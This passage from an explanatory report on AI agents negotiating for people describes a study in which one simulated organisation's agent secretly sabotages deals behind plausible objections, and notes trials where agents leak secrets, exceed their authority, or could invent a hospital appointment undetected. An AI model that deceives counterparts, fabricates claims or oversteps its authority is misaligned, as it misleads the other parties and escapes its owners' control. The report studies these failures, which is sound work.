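How much a leak costs also depends on the rules of the negotiation. Under VCG, household A can admit that a charge is worth £10 to it without raising its own price, but in private bargaining the same admission could cost A the whole £10. An agent therefore has less to keep secret when the mechanism is truthful and the coordinator is trustworthy, although A's agent would still have to protect the reason for A's hospital trip.

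### Knowing whom to trust

Agents that negotiate repeatedly can learn which of the others are reliable. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make good use of what they learn. Five simulated organisations had to agree on a project by choosing one of four options on each of five issues, such as its budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One organisation secretly wanted no agreement and always tried to hide its obstruction behind plausible objections. The same five met for 20 negotiations of up to 15 rounds each.

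After each negotiation, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, which was all it could carry into the next one. The researchers tried three ways of scoring. In one, the agent counts the good and bad behaviour it has seen and a standard formula turns the counts into a score:

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

Here *g* and *b* are the totals of good and bad evidence, with older evidence counting for less. With no evidence the score is 0.5, and with three good observations and one bad one it is 0.67. Of the remaining two methods, one had the language model score the others on five set measures, and one let it choose its own criteria.

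By the fifth negotiation, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Every negotiation had at least one deal that all four honest organisations could accept, and their four votes were enough to pass it.

Under the voting rule, the saboteur and one honest agent could block a deal by voting no. Some agents trusted the proposer but voted no because they hoped for a better deal in a later round. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did, so they voted no too and helped to block it. Unlike firm 1 at the loading bay, these agents judged one another correctly, but they still failed to cooperate.

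Advice on how to use the scores helped some agents. For agents using Grok 4.1 Fast, the agreement rate in one setting rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with scores and advice. The advice brought no significant gain when the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, so agents needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the other agents more accurately but gained less, at most 16 percentage points.

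Sarker and colleagues concentrated on these two models partly because others left little room for improvement. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reached agreement 94.5% of the time without any trust scores. The difficulty may therefore lie with particular models rather than with negotiating agents in general. For organisations that use the weaker models, the advice is an easy fix because it requires no change to the model or the voting rule.

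### How the trials compare

The trials measured such different things that their gains and losses cannot be ranked against one another:

| Trial | Whom the agents represented | Benchmark | Gain or loss | Failure it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 243 paid players | Groups without AI in an earlier study | Group surplus up 8.4 points with a delegate, but uncertain; no clear gain with an advisor or coach | People disregard good recommendations |
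| Anthropic, Project Deal | 69 employees | A weaker model acting for the same people | About two more deals each, and prices about $2.50 better | Owners cannot tell a good agent from a poor one |
| Anthropic, Project Swap | Employees in six offices | The owners' own rankings of books | 61% of pairs in the right order, against 50% by guessing | Agents lack private information |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Simulated users of shared resources | One agent serving everyone | Worse results for the group | Loyal agents avoid sacrifices |
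| *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* | Simulated customers | The same market before everyone had an agent | Net welfare down 88%; prices recover most of it | Requests overwhelm those who receive them |
| Liu | Simulated owners | A careful rule-based agent, which succeeds 92% of the time | Success rates of 6% to 75% | Agents leak secrets or exceed their authority |
| Sarker and colleagues | Simulated organisations | The same agents without trust scores | Up to 23 points more agreements, with advice on using the scores | Agents do not act on justified trust |

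The chip game compared delegates with people bargaining unaided. Delegates can beat unaided bargaining and still do worse than a well-designed central mechanism, so the game doesn't show whether personal agents are better than a central coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues made that more relevant comparison, but in simulation. A trial on a real street would need to let the same households use both systems, with enough money at stake to make exaggeration worthwhile.

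The results in the table do not measure how often agents slant their reports in their owners' favour. Liu proposes a way to detect false statements to the other side but leaves such statements out of the results. An agent that invented a hospital appointment to get its owner a charge could therefore still count as faithful.
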